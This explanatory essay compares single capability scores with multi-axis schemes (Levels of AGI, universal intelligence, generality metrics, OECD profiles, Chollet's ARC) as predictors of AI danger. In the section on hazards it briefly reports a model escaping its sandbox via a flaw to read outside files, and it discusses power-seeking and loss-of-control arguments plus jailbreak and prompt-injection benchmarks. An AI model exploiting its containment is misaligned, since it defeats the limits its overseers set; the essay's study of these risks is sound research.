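# Scoring AI systems on separate axes: generality, performance, autonomy and task length, and what each says about danger

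## What it means to score an AI system on one scale or on several

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how well they do a task, how many kinds of task they can do, how long a job they can finish and how much they do without a human involved. Researchers, companies and regulators rate these properties in two ways. One way is to compress them into a single number, called a capability scalar. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines the results of many benchmarks (standardised tests) into one score. The other way is to give each property its own scale, or axis. The Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence) matrix, for example, rates the depth of a system's performance separately from the breadth of its tasks. Several axes describe a system more fully than one number does, but it is much less clear whether they are a better guide to how dangerous it is.

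Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a neural network, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, but safeguards block it from certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents a newer pair with the same arrangement.

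Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 should score alike on a mathematics test, since the same network answers the questions. But most people would call Mythos the more dangerous if an anonymous stranger had access to both. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the first announcement of such a pair, warned that without safeguards people could misuse the model's cybersecurity abilities to cause serious damage. Fable 5 therefore passed queries on some topics to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, so a broad average of test scores could easily miss it. Danger also depends on the users, so a vetted security team with Mythos may well be less of a worry than a large unvetted public with Fable.

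Models with similar capability scores can also differ widely in safety, and which one is safer can depend on the harm being tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares models from several developers. Two of them, Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-Large, had reported scores of 46.7% and 44.0% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. On AgentHarm, which asks a model with tools to carry out harmful tasks in several steps, Llama scored 0.78 for safety and Mistral 0.24, where 1 is safest. On InjecAgent, which tests whether a model obeys malicious instructions planted in the data its tools return, Llama scored 0.35 and Mistral 0.81.

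### Models, systems and agents

A model is the trained network by itself, and a system is the model together with its tools, permissions and human oversight. Fable and Mythos are two systems built on the same model. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), defines a system in nearly the same way, as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. Anthropic evaluates Mythos to measure the model's underlying abilities and Fable to learn what the public will encounter, so a reader who confuses the two will misread the results.

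"Agent" is harder to define. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition, and the ones they collected differ. OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition stresses that the model directs its own processes and use of tools. Bengio and colleagues require an agent to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. All three definitions include some independence, which makes it awkward to rate independence on its own axis, because a closely supervised system would not count as an agent at all. It is cleaner to call any system that takes actions through tools an agent, however closely a person supervises it. Lassiter and Bent likewise treat autonomy as one of five dimensions of "agenticness", which they consider a matter of degree. The other four are interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation,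 goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time.

Capability covers what a system can do, and how well, under given conditions. It leaves out propensity (what the system tends to do) and opportunity (what its surroundings let it do). Llama and Mistral differed at least partly in propensity, and Fable and Mythos in opportunity.

### Hazards and three kinds of harm

"Dangerous" needs some unpacking too. In the glossary by Bengio and colleagues, a hazard is any event or activity that could cause harm, and risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply and add. If hazard $i$ has probability $p_i$ over a year and severity $s_i$, the expected harm is

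$$R=\sum_i p_i s_i .$$

Suppose a customer-service chatbot will certainly make 10,000 wrong refunds a year at $10 each, while an agent that manages a power company's software has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $100 million blackout. The expected loss is $100,000 in both cases, yet few regulators would treat the two alike. An axis may also affect only the likelihood of harm or only its size. For instance, wider permissions can make a mistake more damaging without making it more frequent.

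Harms also differ in how they arise. In misuse, a person intentionally uses a system to do damage, for example by having it write malicious software. In an accident, nobody means to do harm, but the system fails to do what its developer or user intended, for example by inventing a medical reference. Loss of control means a system acts beyond the limits its operators set. It ranges from a single unauthorised effect to a lasting inability to stop the system.

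Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for the far end of that range, where nobody has a clear path to regaining control, and they classify it, along with ordinary unreliability, as a malfunction. The broader usage has the advantage of covering cases that we can already study. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. Bengio and colleagues also discuss systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market. Those risks arise from how whole societies take up AI, so we can learn little about them from an individual system's score.

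Capability may relate differently to misuse, accidents and loss of control. A more capable system gives a criminal better help. It may make fewer mistakes per task and so cause fewer accidents, unless people respond by trusting it with riskier work. Capability matters for loss of control only if the system also has some tendency to overstep its limits.

### Arguments that treat ability as one quantity

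Much of the debate about AI risk nonetheless runs on a single quantity. The thought is natural enough: a more capable system can bring about more, so it can bring about more harm. A more technical version replaces capability with the strength of optimisation, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* shows how one might measure that. Take all possible outcomes, rank them by the system's preferences, and count those at least as good as the outcome it achieved. If $N$ outcomes are possible and $n$ of them are that good, the system's optimisation power in bits is

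$$\log_2\frac{N}{n}.$$

A system that hits a one-in-a-million target scores about 20 bits. The calculation takes the preference ranking as an input, so a system that searches for a vaccine and one that searches for a nerve agent can both score 20 bits. Danger depends on what the target is just as much as on how small it is, and the score measures only the size.

One dispute over the standard argument for existential risk from AI is about whether ability is one thing or several. In the version that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon formalised, the first premise is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon object that "intelligence" means something different in each premise. Häggström, who has put forward versions of the argument himself, explains their objection in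 *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). The first premise concerns general intelligence, while the second concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to reason in the service of whatever goal one has. If those are different abilities, a system could be high on one and not on the other, and the two premises together would not support the conclusion. Müller and Cannon also ask whether the argument survives if both premises use the same sense of "intelligence".

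Other arguments for concern explicitly include conditions besides intelligence. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) rests on the hypothesis that suitably intelligent and strategic agents, if they plan in suitable ways, will have reason to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any objective. Carlsmith grants that systems that do not seek power can still do a lot of harm, but only as much as their existing power allows.

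Some sceptics also separate intelligence from autonomy, but they do so to argue against AI risk. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes a writer who rejects the popular dystopia because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". The survey counters that intelligence with little or no free will can still be dangerous. That is true of misuse and accidents, which don't require the machine to have a will of its own. The sceptic's point is a stronger objection to worries about loss of control.

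*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats a system's effective power as a function of several factors rather than a single quantity. It does not assume that raising any one factor raises risk, and it distinguishes effective power from harmful behaviour. A specialised system can pose serious risks without being broadly superior to humans if many people rely on it for important decisions. Greater capability can also strengthen safeguards. This is a sensible way to organise the problem, but it is a conceptual scheme, and adding variables does not necessarily improve forecasts.

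### The test of incremental predictive value

An axis is worth scoring separately if it measures something the other axes don't. Finding that systems with high scores on it cause more harm doesn't establish this, because almost everything about AI systems has been rising together. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined dozens of models and safety benchmarks and found that many of the benchmarks correlate highly with general capability, so they may be measuring it a second time. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a checklist for researchers, already included a similar question about whether general cognitive ability strongly predicts the skill under study.

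The right demand is stricter. An axis predicts danger better than overall capability only if it improves predictions of harm with capability held fixed. The size of the improvement is the axis's incremental predictive value. Write $H$ for harm, $A$ for the score on the axis and $C$ for capability, and let $r$ stand for the correlation between two of them. The correlation that remains between axis and harm once capability is held fixed, in the simple linear case, is

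$$r_{HA\cdot C}=\frac{r_{HA}-r_{HC}\,r_{AC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{HC}^2)(1-r_{AC}^2)}} .$$

It is zero exactly when $r_{HA}=r_{HC}\,r_{AC}$, that is, when the axis and harm are only as correlated as we would expect from each one's correlation with capability.

An invented example of 300 systems, 100 at each of three capability levels, shows how an impressive axis can fail. The axis is whether a system can finish day-long tasks, and the outcome is whether it caused a harmful incident within a year.

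| Capability | Short tasks only: incidents / systems | Day-long tasks: incidents / systems |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 / 90 (10%) | 1 / 10 (10%) |
| Medium | 15 / 50 (30%) | 15 / 50 (30%) |
| High | 5 / 10 (50%) | 45 / 90 (50%) |
| All | 29 / 150 (19%) | 61 / 150 (41%) |

In the bottom row, systems that can finish day-long tasks cause incidents at twice the rate of the others. Within each level of capability, however, the rates are identical, so the axis adds nothing for anyone who already knows a system's capability. The formula gives the same result. With the levels coded 1, 2 and 3, capability correlates 0.36 with harm and 0.65 with the axis, and the product of the two is 0.23, which is the correlation between the axis and harm. If ten of the medium-level incidents moved from the left column to the right, the rates at that level would become 10% and 50%. The axis would then pass the test,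 because it would separate the riskier half of the hundred medium-level systems from the safer half, while capability alone would still forecast 30% for all of them.

An axis can also pass without a raw correlation with incidents. For example, if companies gave broad permissions mainly to weak systems, breadth of permissions might be uncorrelated with incidents overall but still predict them among systems of equal ability.

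Capability can only be measured indirectly, through test scores, and the error in those scores can make a useless axis look useful. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with a simulation in which swimming-pool deaths and ice-cream sales have a correlation of 0.49 because heat raises both. When they controlled for heat using people's rough ratings of it, a correlation of 0.33 remained. When they used recorded temperatures instead, it fell to −0.02. The noisy ratings left a spurious link in 92% of 10,000 repetitions. Larger samples make the problem worse because they make the leftover confounding easier to detect and mistake for a real effect. A composite of benchmarks is a similarly noisy measure of capability, so another axis may look useful merely because it picks up some of the ability that the composite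 missed.

Wang and colleagues applied a test of this kind to AI models from 2024 and 2025. They ranked the models on each measure, removed the part of both the safety score and the outcome that a composite of two knowledge tests could predict, and correlated what was left. The composite correlated 0.60 with success on simulated customer-service tasks, and none of the three widely run safety scores detectably improved the prediction. Task success is a poor measure of harm, however. AgentHarm was a better predictor of a more relevant outcome, resistance to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. With the composite held fixed, the correlation was 0.72 across 19 models.

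AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both score whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so much of their agreement may come from measuring the same thing twice. The 0.72 is also imprecise, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. The null results are uncertain too, because with so few models the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. Wang and colleagues themselves found an apparent trade-off between two safety scores across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but across eighteen models the correlation was 0.02.

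An axis may still be useful even if it doesn't improve forecasts of accidents. Classifications give agencies common labels for their inventories of AI systems and help people settle who is responsible for what. A hospital, for example, has to know which decisions a system leaves to its staff. These uses require different people to apply the labels in the same way. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, tested whether they do with more than 360 respondents, who made over 1,800 classifications. Respondents judged a system's impact more consistently than its autonomy. They did better on autonomy when the levels were called "action", "decision" and "perception" than when they were called high, medium and low.

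## Breadth and depth of performance

A chess program may play one game better than any human, while a chatbot answers questions about almost anything with uneven results. To say which is more capable, we have to decide how to weigh breadth against depth. Some researchers combine the two into one number, some score each on its own scale, and others publish a profile of separate abilities.

### Universal intelligence

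Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, folded them into one number. Informally, they take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this exact, they picture an agent that takes actions in an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. An environment might be a chess game, a maze or a series of coin tosses to guess, and its rewards define the goal. The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

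$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}.$$

Here $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The formula captures depth through $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$, the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$, and breadth by summing over every environment in $E$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

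Suppose there were only three environments, one with a complexity of 2 bits and two with a complexity of 3 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A specialist that earns the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing elsewhere scores 1/4. A generalist that earns half the reward in all three also scores 1/4, so the score alone doesn't distinguish breadth from depth.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Ordinary intelligence tests rely on it too. For example, the correct next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*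 (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The dispute matters because the weights can determine which agent scores higher. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that two agents can switch ranks if we measure program length on a different reference computer, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines.

The formula can't be used as a practical test because no algorithm can calculate $K$. Legg and Hutter offer it as a definition, and suggest that testers might approximate it by generating random programs, treating each as an environment, and measuring how well the agent does.

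They also conclude that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low. It excels at chess, but chess carries little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue scores poorly everywhere else. A crude learner that just keeps a table of which actions were rewarded after which observations would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns almost everywhere.

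It makes sense for a measure of general intelligence to rank a chess specialist below a crude learner, but such a measure would be a poor warning of danger. It would also rank a specialist in designing pathogens below the crude learner.

### The Levels of AGI matrix

Sixteen years later Legg helped to write a paper that pulled breadth and depth apart again. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper behind the Levels of AGI matrix, reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them:

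1. A definition should concern what a system can do and ignore how it does it, so an AGI need not think like a person or be conscious.
2. It should include both generality and performance.
3. It should require cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks.
4. It should concern what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.
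5. The test tasks should resemble things that people value in real life.
6. It should describe stages on a path and not a single finish line.

The matrix that follows from these principles has a row for each level of performance and two columns for generality. Narrow systems handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

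| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
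| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics, and so rated them Emerging overall. A September 2025 revision of the paper keeps these ratings, but they are out of date because much stronger models have replaced those chatbots.

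The levels describe a system's potential, and people may get less out of it in practice. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert but thought it might perform only at the Competent level for most users, because writing good prompts for it was hard. That difficulty does little to reduce the risk of misuse, since a determined criminal can learn to write good prompts.

Morris and colleagues also connect the levels to danger. They expect Expert AGI to displace many workers but make fewer mistakes than its predecessors, and they place most worries about extreme risks at the two highest levels. Below Expert AGI, and for all narrow systems, they expect risk to come mainly from how people use the technology. These forecasts are not based on incident data. Most of them also concern general systems moving up the performance levels, and a single capability score would record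 that progress just as well.

"Levels of AGI" warns that the order in which a system gains its skills may matter, and that gaining strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning could be dangerous. A single score would not show this order. Even the paper's matrix of performance and generality would miss it, because it combines both skills into one overall level.

### Objections to the matrix

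The matrix has six levels of performance but only two of generality, so it isn't obvious where to put a program that has mastered fifty video games, or an office assistant that handles only law, tax and accounting. Morris and colleagues partly address this by defining generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level, a range that can be wider or narrower. A system might be Competent at 80% of tasks, Expert at 30% and Exceptional at 5%. They recommend that developers publish this mixture of levels for their models, which would be more informative than a cell in the matrix. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's framework for AI agents goes further by grading generality itself.

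Any such percentage requires a list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues don't supply one. They leave open which tasks should count, what share of them a system must pass and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. They argue that nobody could list everything a general system can do, so testers should keep adding tasks to the benchmark. Testers can then show fairly easily that a system falls short of a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. It is harder to show that a system has reached the level. In one passage, a system that passes the majority of the benchmark qualifies for practical purposes. In another, they expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%. A system that passed 60% of the tasks would meet only the first standard.

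A system's rating also depends on which humans it is compared with. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill, so for English writing they would count only people who are literate and fluent in English. But they don't say how much skill someone needs to be included. A chess program that plays as well as the median tournament player is Competent if the sample consists of tournament players, but could be Expert if it includes everyone who knows the rules.

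The top level, Level 5, requires a system to outperform 100% of humans. In *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with a rival rating scheme, considers this standard too abstract to measure easily. Legg and Hutter had already raised a more basic worry about scales that compare machines with a population, as IQ does. Some machines may be many orders of magnitude better than others, and such scales handle differences that large badly. Two systems that beat every human both get Level 5, however far apart they are, and the difference between them may matter a great deal for how much harm they could do.

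### Generality as consistency across difficulty

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, propose a graded measure of generality that requires neither a human comparison group nor a division of tasks into subjects, but it does need a difficulty score for every task. Ideally, this score is based on a property of the task itself, such as the number of items to remember in a memory test. Failing that, researchers can estimate difficulty from how other agents perform, but the results then depend on which agents they use. ADeLe, a later method for profiling language models, also starts from the demands that tasks make.

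Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that a system solves. For most systems, this curve starts high on the easy tasks and falls as the tasks get harder. Capability is the area under it:

$$\Psi=\int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh .$$

If a system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, its capability is simply that difficulty. Generality, written $\Gamma$, depends on how closely the real curve resembles such a clean step:

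$$M=\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh,\qquad S=\sqrt{2M-\Psi^2},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{1}{S}.$$

$M$ is larger when more of the successes lie at high difficulties. A clean step gives $M=\Psi^2/2$, the lowest value for a given area, so its spread $S$ is zero. Moving successes from easy tasks to hard ones while keeping the area the same raises the spread and lowers generality. This is because capability already gives credit for the total, while generality measures whether the system has covered the easy tasks first.

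A steady system that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above has a capability of 5. So does a patchy system that solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 10. For the steady system, $M$ is 12.5 and the spread is $\sqrt{25-25}=0$, so its generality is infinite. For the patchy system, $M$ is 25 and the spread is $\sqrt{50-25}=5$, so its generality is 0.2. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also define a normalised version of generality that runs from −1 to +1. The table also includes an upside-down system, which fails everything up to difficulty 5 and solves everything from there to 10.

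| System | Capability | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5 | 0 | Infinite | +1 |
| Patchy | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Upside-down | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

These systems would be dangerous in different ways. An operator can trust the steady one with anything below difficulty 5 and knows it will fail at anything harder. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues likewise say that general agents are more predictable. The patchy system will fail at some trivial jobs, which makes accidents hard to foresee. It will also solve half the tasks of difficulty 9, none of which the steady system can do.

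How much the patchy system would help a criminal depends on why it fails. If its failures are random, the criminal can keep trying until it succeeds. If it solves every problem in chemistry and none in law, the criminal gets help with chemistry on the first try but never gets help with law. Its generality is 0.2 in either case, so that score doesn't show how much the system would help.

This sense of generality describes how consistently a system performs within the set of tasks the tester chose, not how many subjects it covers. Deep Blue is a standard example of a narrow system, cited by Legg and Hutter and by Morris and colleagues. Yet Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculated generality for programs in the World Computer Chess Championship, using each opponent's final score to measure how hard it was to beat. A program that defeats every weaker opponent and loses to every stronger one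 would be perfectly general by this measure, even though it can only play chess.

If that set is varied enough, the measure can identify a specialist even when no one has named its specialism. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on puzzles that involve finding a missing letter in a series. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions did very well overall but failed simple series that followed other patterns. They scored high on capability and lower than most of the humans on generality.

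A separate score for generality would be redundant if generality always rose with capability. Among 496 people who solved maze puzzles, the correlation between capability and normalised generality was 0.03. In an image-recognition experiment with humans, macaques and six types of neural network, the correlation was 0.92, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suspect the experiment's design may have produced that figure.

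The correlation between generality and capability can also depend on how one defines difficulty. Across 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, it was −0.32 when a flower counted as difficult because its closest lookalikes belonged to other species, and 0.11 when difficulty meant the number of steps a decision tree needed to classify the flower. So generality and capability don't always increase together, but we shouldn't compare scores from tests that define difficulty differently. These experiments also didn't measure harm, so they don't show whether consistent systems cause less of it.

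### Profiles of separate abilities

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates AI separately on nine scales, from level 1 for problems that researchers solved long ago to level 5 for a full match with the corresponding human ability. As of November 2024, language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory were at level 3. Social interaction, problem solving, metacognition and critical thinking, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence were at level 2. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026.

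Each rating describes the best systems in its field, so different ratings often describe different systems. Creativity is rated level 3 because of systems such as AlphaZero, a game-playing program, while the OECD considers large language models typical level 2 systems on that scale. The robotics rating is based on delivery robots and industrial automation. Since the profile doesn't describe any one system, we can't compare it with a single system's safety record.

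The levels are also hard to compare across scales. For example, AI systems stop making up facts at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but they can evaluate their own knowledge critically at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD admits that it may need to harmonise the levels. Thirty computer scientists, psychologists and testing experts helped to develop them, relying on their own judgement where good tests didn't exist. The scheme is mainly meant to inform policy on work and education. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* describes a further OECD paper that matches the nine scales to the demands of different occupations.

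*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rates individual models. It defines AGI as an AI that thinks with at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results, and makes each worth ten points.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
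|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total depends heavily on the weights. A third of the 30-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 comes from seeing and hearing. Speech recognition is worth 4 points and deduction only 2, which would be an odd weighting for estimating danger. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights and asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede this. They warn that a model could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend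 publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

The underlying theory doesn't settle the matter either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that whoever adapts human tests to machines still has to choose the weights and the rule for combining scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues use an arithmetic mean, which lets a high score on one ability make up for a low score on another. Using the lowest score instead would give GPT-5 a zero.

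The choice of abilities matters as well. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives half of its generality score to sensing and movement:

$$G=0.5\,\overline{g}_{\text{cognitive}}+0.5\,g_{\text{sensorimotor}} .$$

Each domain is scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and $\overline{g}_{\text{cognitive}}$ is the average over the cognitive domains. A system that scores 1 in every cognitive domain and 0 for sensing and movement would score 0.5 overall. Generality here means the number of domains covered, so it is largely unrelated to the consistency that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measure.

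Google DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues), which lists ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. Testers would give the same tasks to an AI system and a large sample of people, keeping the tasks private so that developers couldn't train on them. For each faculty, they would record the percentage of people the system outperforms.

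This proposal defines its human comparison group more clearly than the Levels of AGI matrix does, as a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. It also sets the goal at the 99th percentile instead of outperforming everyone, because the uncertainty in an estimate of the very best human score is hard to quantify. But changing the comparison group changes what the percentiles mean. A system that outperforms 60% of tax lawyers on tax questions is Competent in the matrix, but it would probably rank near the top among adults in general.

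Burnell and colleagues don't rate any real systems, and their three sample profiles are hypothetical. They found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) therefore announced a public competition to build the missing tests. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so neither scheme offers a profile of the current leading models.

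The two groups disagree about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues see web search as a workaround that hides a model's unreliable memory, and very long prompts as a substitute for storing what it learns. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools and give the human participants the same tools. Testing the whole system seems better for judging danger, because a cyberattack does as much harm whether the AI remembered the software flaw or looked it up. But a developer can then change the score by adding a tool, without changing the model.

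Burnell and colleagues don't present their profile as a measure of safety. They note that propensities, such as a system's willingness to take risks, will significantly affect its safety, and leave these for separate study. They also say researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

Hendrycks and colleagues separate danger from generality even more explicitly. They define "Pandemic AI", which can engineer new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which can carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, and they say that such systems could arrive before or after AGI. Their AGI score would be a poor guide to when these systems will arrive, because it only measures ability up to the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a model that was far better at mathematics couldn't score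 higher there. A model could also learn to design pathogens without gaining any points.

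## Skill and the efficiency of learning new skills

The Levels of AGI matrix and the profiles of separate abilities describe what a system can do when tested. They don't measure how much training the system needed or how quickly it could learn something new. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that intelligence lies in the learning and not in the resulting skill. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests based on this idea.

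### Chollet's argument

Chollet's case comes down to five steps:

1. Developers can raise a system's skill at a known task as far as they like, either by building in knowledge of the task or by training on more data.
2. Neither method has to make the system any better at unfamiliar tasks.
3. High skill at a known task therefore doesn't show that a system can cope with unfamiliar ones.
4. Intelligence is the ability to cope with unfamiliar tasks by learning.
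5. A measure of intelligence must therefore take into account how much built-in knowledge and experience went into a skill, and how far the task departs from what the system has already seen.

Deep Blue illustrates the built-in route. It beat the world chess champion, but neither the program nor the work behind it carried over to much besides similar board games. For the data route, Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores every situation it has seen with the right response. In a new situation, it copies the response from the nearest match. With enough recorded play, such a table could master any video game, though it barely learns in the ordinary sense.

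People easily overlook the difference between having a skill and learning new skills efficiently, because skill is good evidence of intelligence in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. But a machine may have acquired the same skill in a way that gave it no other abilities.

Step 4 is a definition, and it's the easiest step to reject. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, questions whether our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. Chollet himself claims only that his definition is useful, not that it's the one true definition. The definition matters little for a study of danger, because the first three steps already imply that skill and learning efficiency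 are different properties.

### The formula

For a system that goes through one fixed course of training on each task, Chollet's formula simplifies to

$$I=\underset{T\,\in\,\text{scope}}{\text{average}}\left[\,v_T\,\theta_T\,\frac{GD_T}{P_T+E_T}\right].$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving task $T$, and $v_T$ is the value we place on reaching it. The full version also averages over a system's possible courses of training, so a system that reaches the required skill only some of the time gets a lower score.

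The scope is the set of tasks that we care about and the system can learn. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence covers every environment a computer could simulate, but Chollet thinks a measure has to start from a chosen set of tasks, because even human intelligence is specialised. For instance, people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one.

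The other three terms refer to the shortest program that solves the task well enough. Priors, $P_T$, are the share of that program's information that the system contains before training. Knowledge unrelated to the task hardly counts. Experience, $E_T$, is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, measured on the same scale. Information that the system fails to absorb counts again if the system receives it again, so slow learners accumulate more experience.

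Generalization difficulty, $GD_T$, is the share of the solution left unexplained by everything the system contained at the start, combined with the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training. It runs from 0 to 1, and is zero if the behaviour that worked in training also works in the final test, because then the system has nothing to adapt to.

Suppose three systems end up playing an unfamiliar card game equally well, with a skill of 0.9, and the game has a value of 1. The training material contains relevant information equal to 0.3 of the solution. The fast learner absorbs it all the first time it sees the material. The slow learner absorbs nothing until the sixth time, so its experience is 6 × 0.3 = 1.8. The third system needs no training because its programmers wrote the whole strategy into it.

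| System | Skill | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Contribution to $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Slow learner | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| Pre-programmed | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test of card-playing skill would give all three the same score. On Chollet's measure, the fast learner scores four times as high as the slow one, and the pre-programmed system scores zero. In practice, nobody can fill in such a table for a real system, because priors, experience and generalization difficulty all depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot be computed and which Legg and Hutter also use.

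### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's practical substitute is a test meant to hold priors and experience roughly constant, so that differences in skill reflect differences in learning. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The tasks require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can be inside one another. There are too few examples for much practice, and each task has its own rule, so memorised answers shouldn't help. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but uses rules with more steps. People take about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 in the first version.

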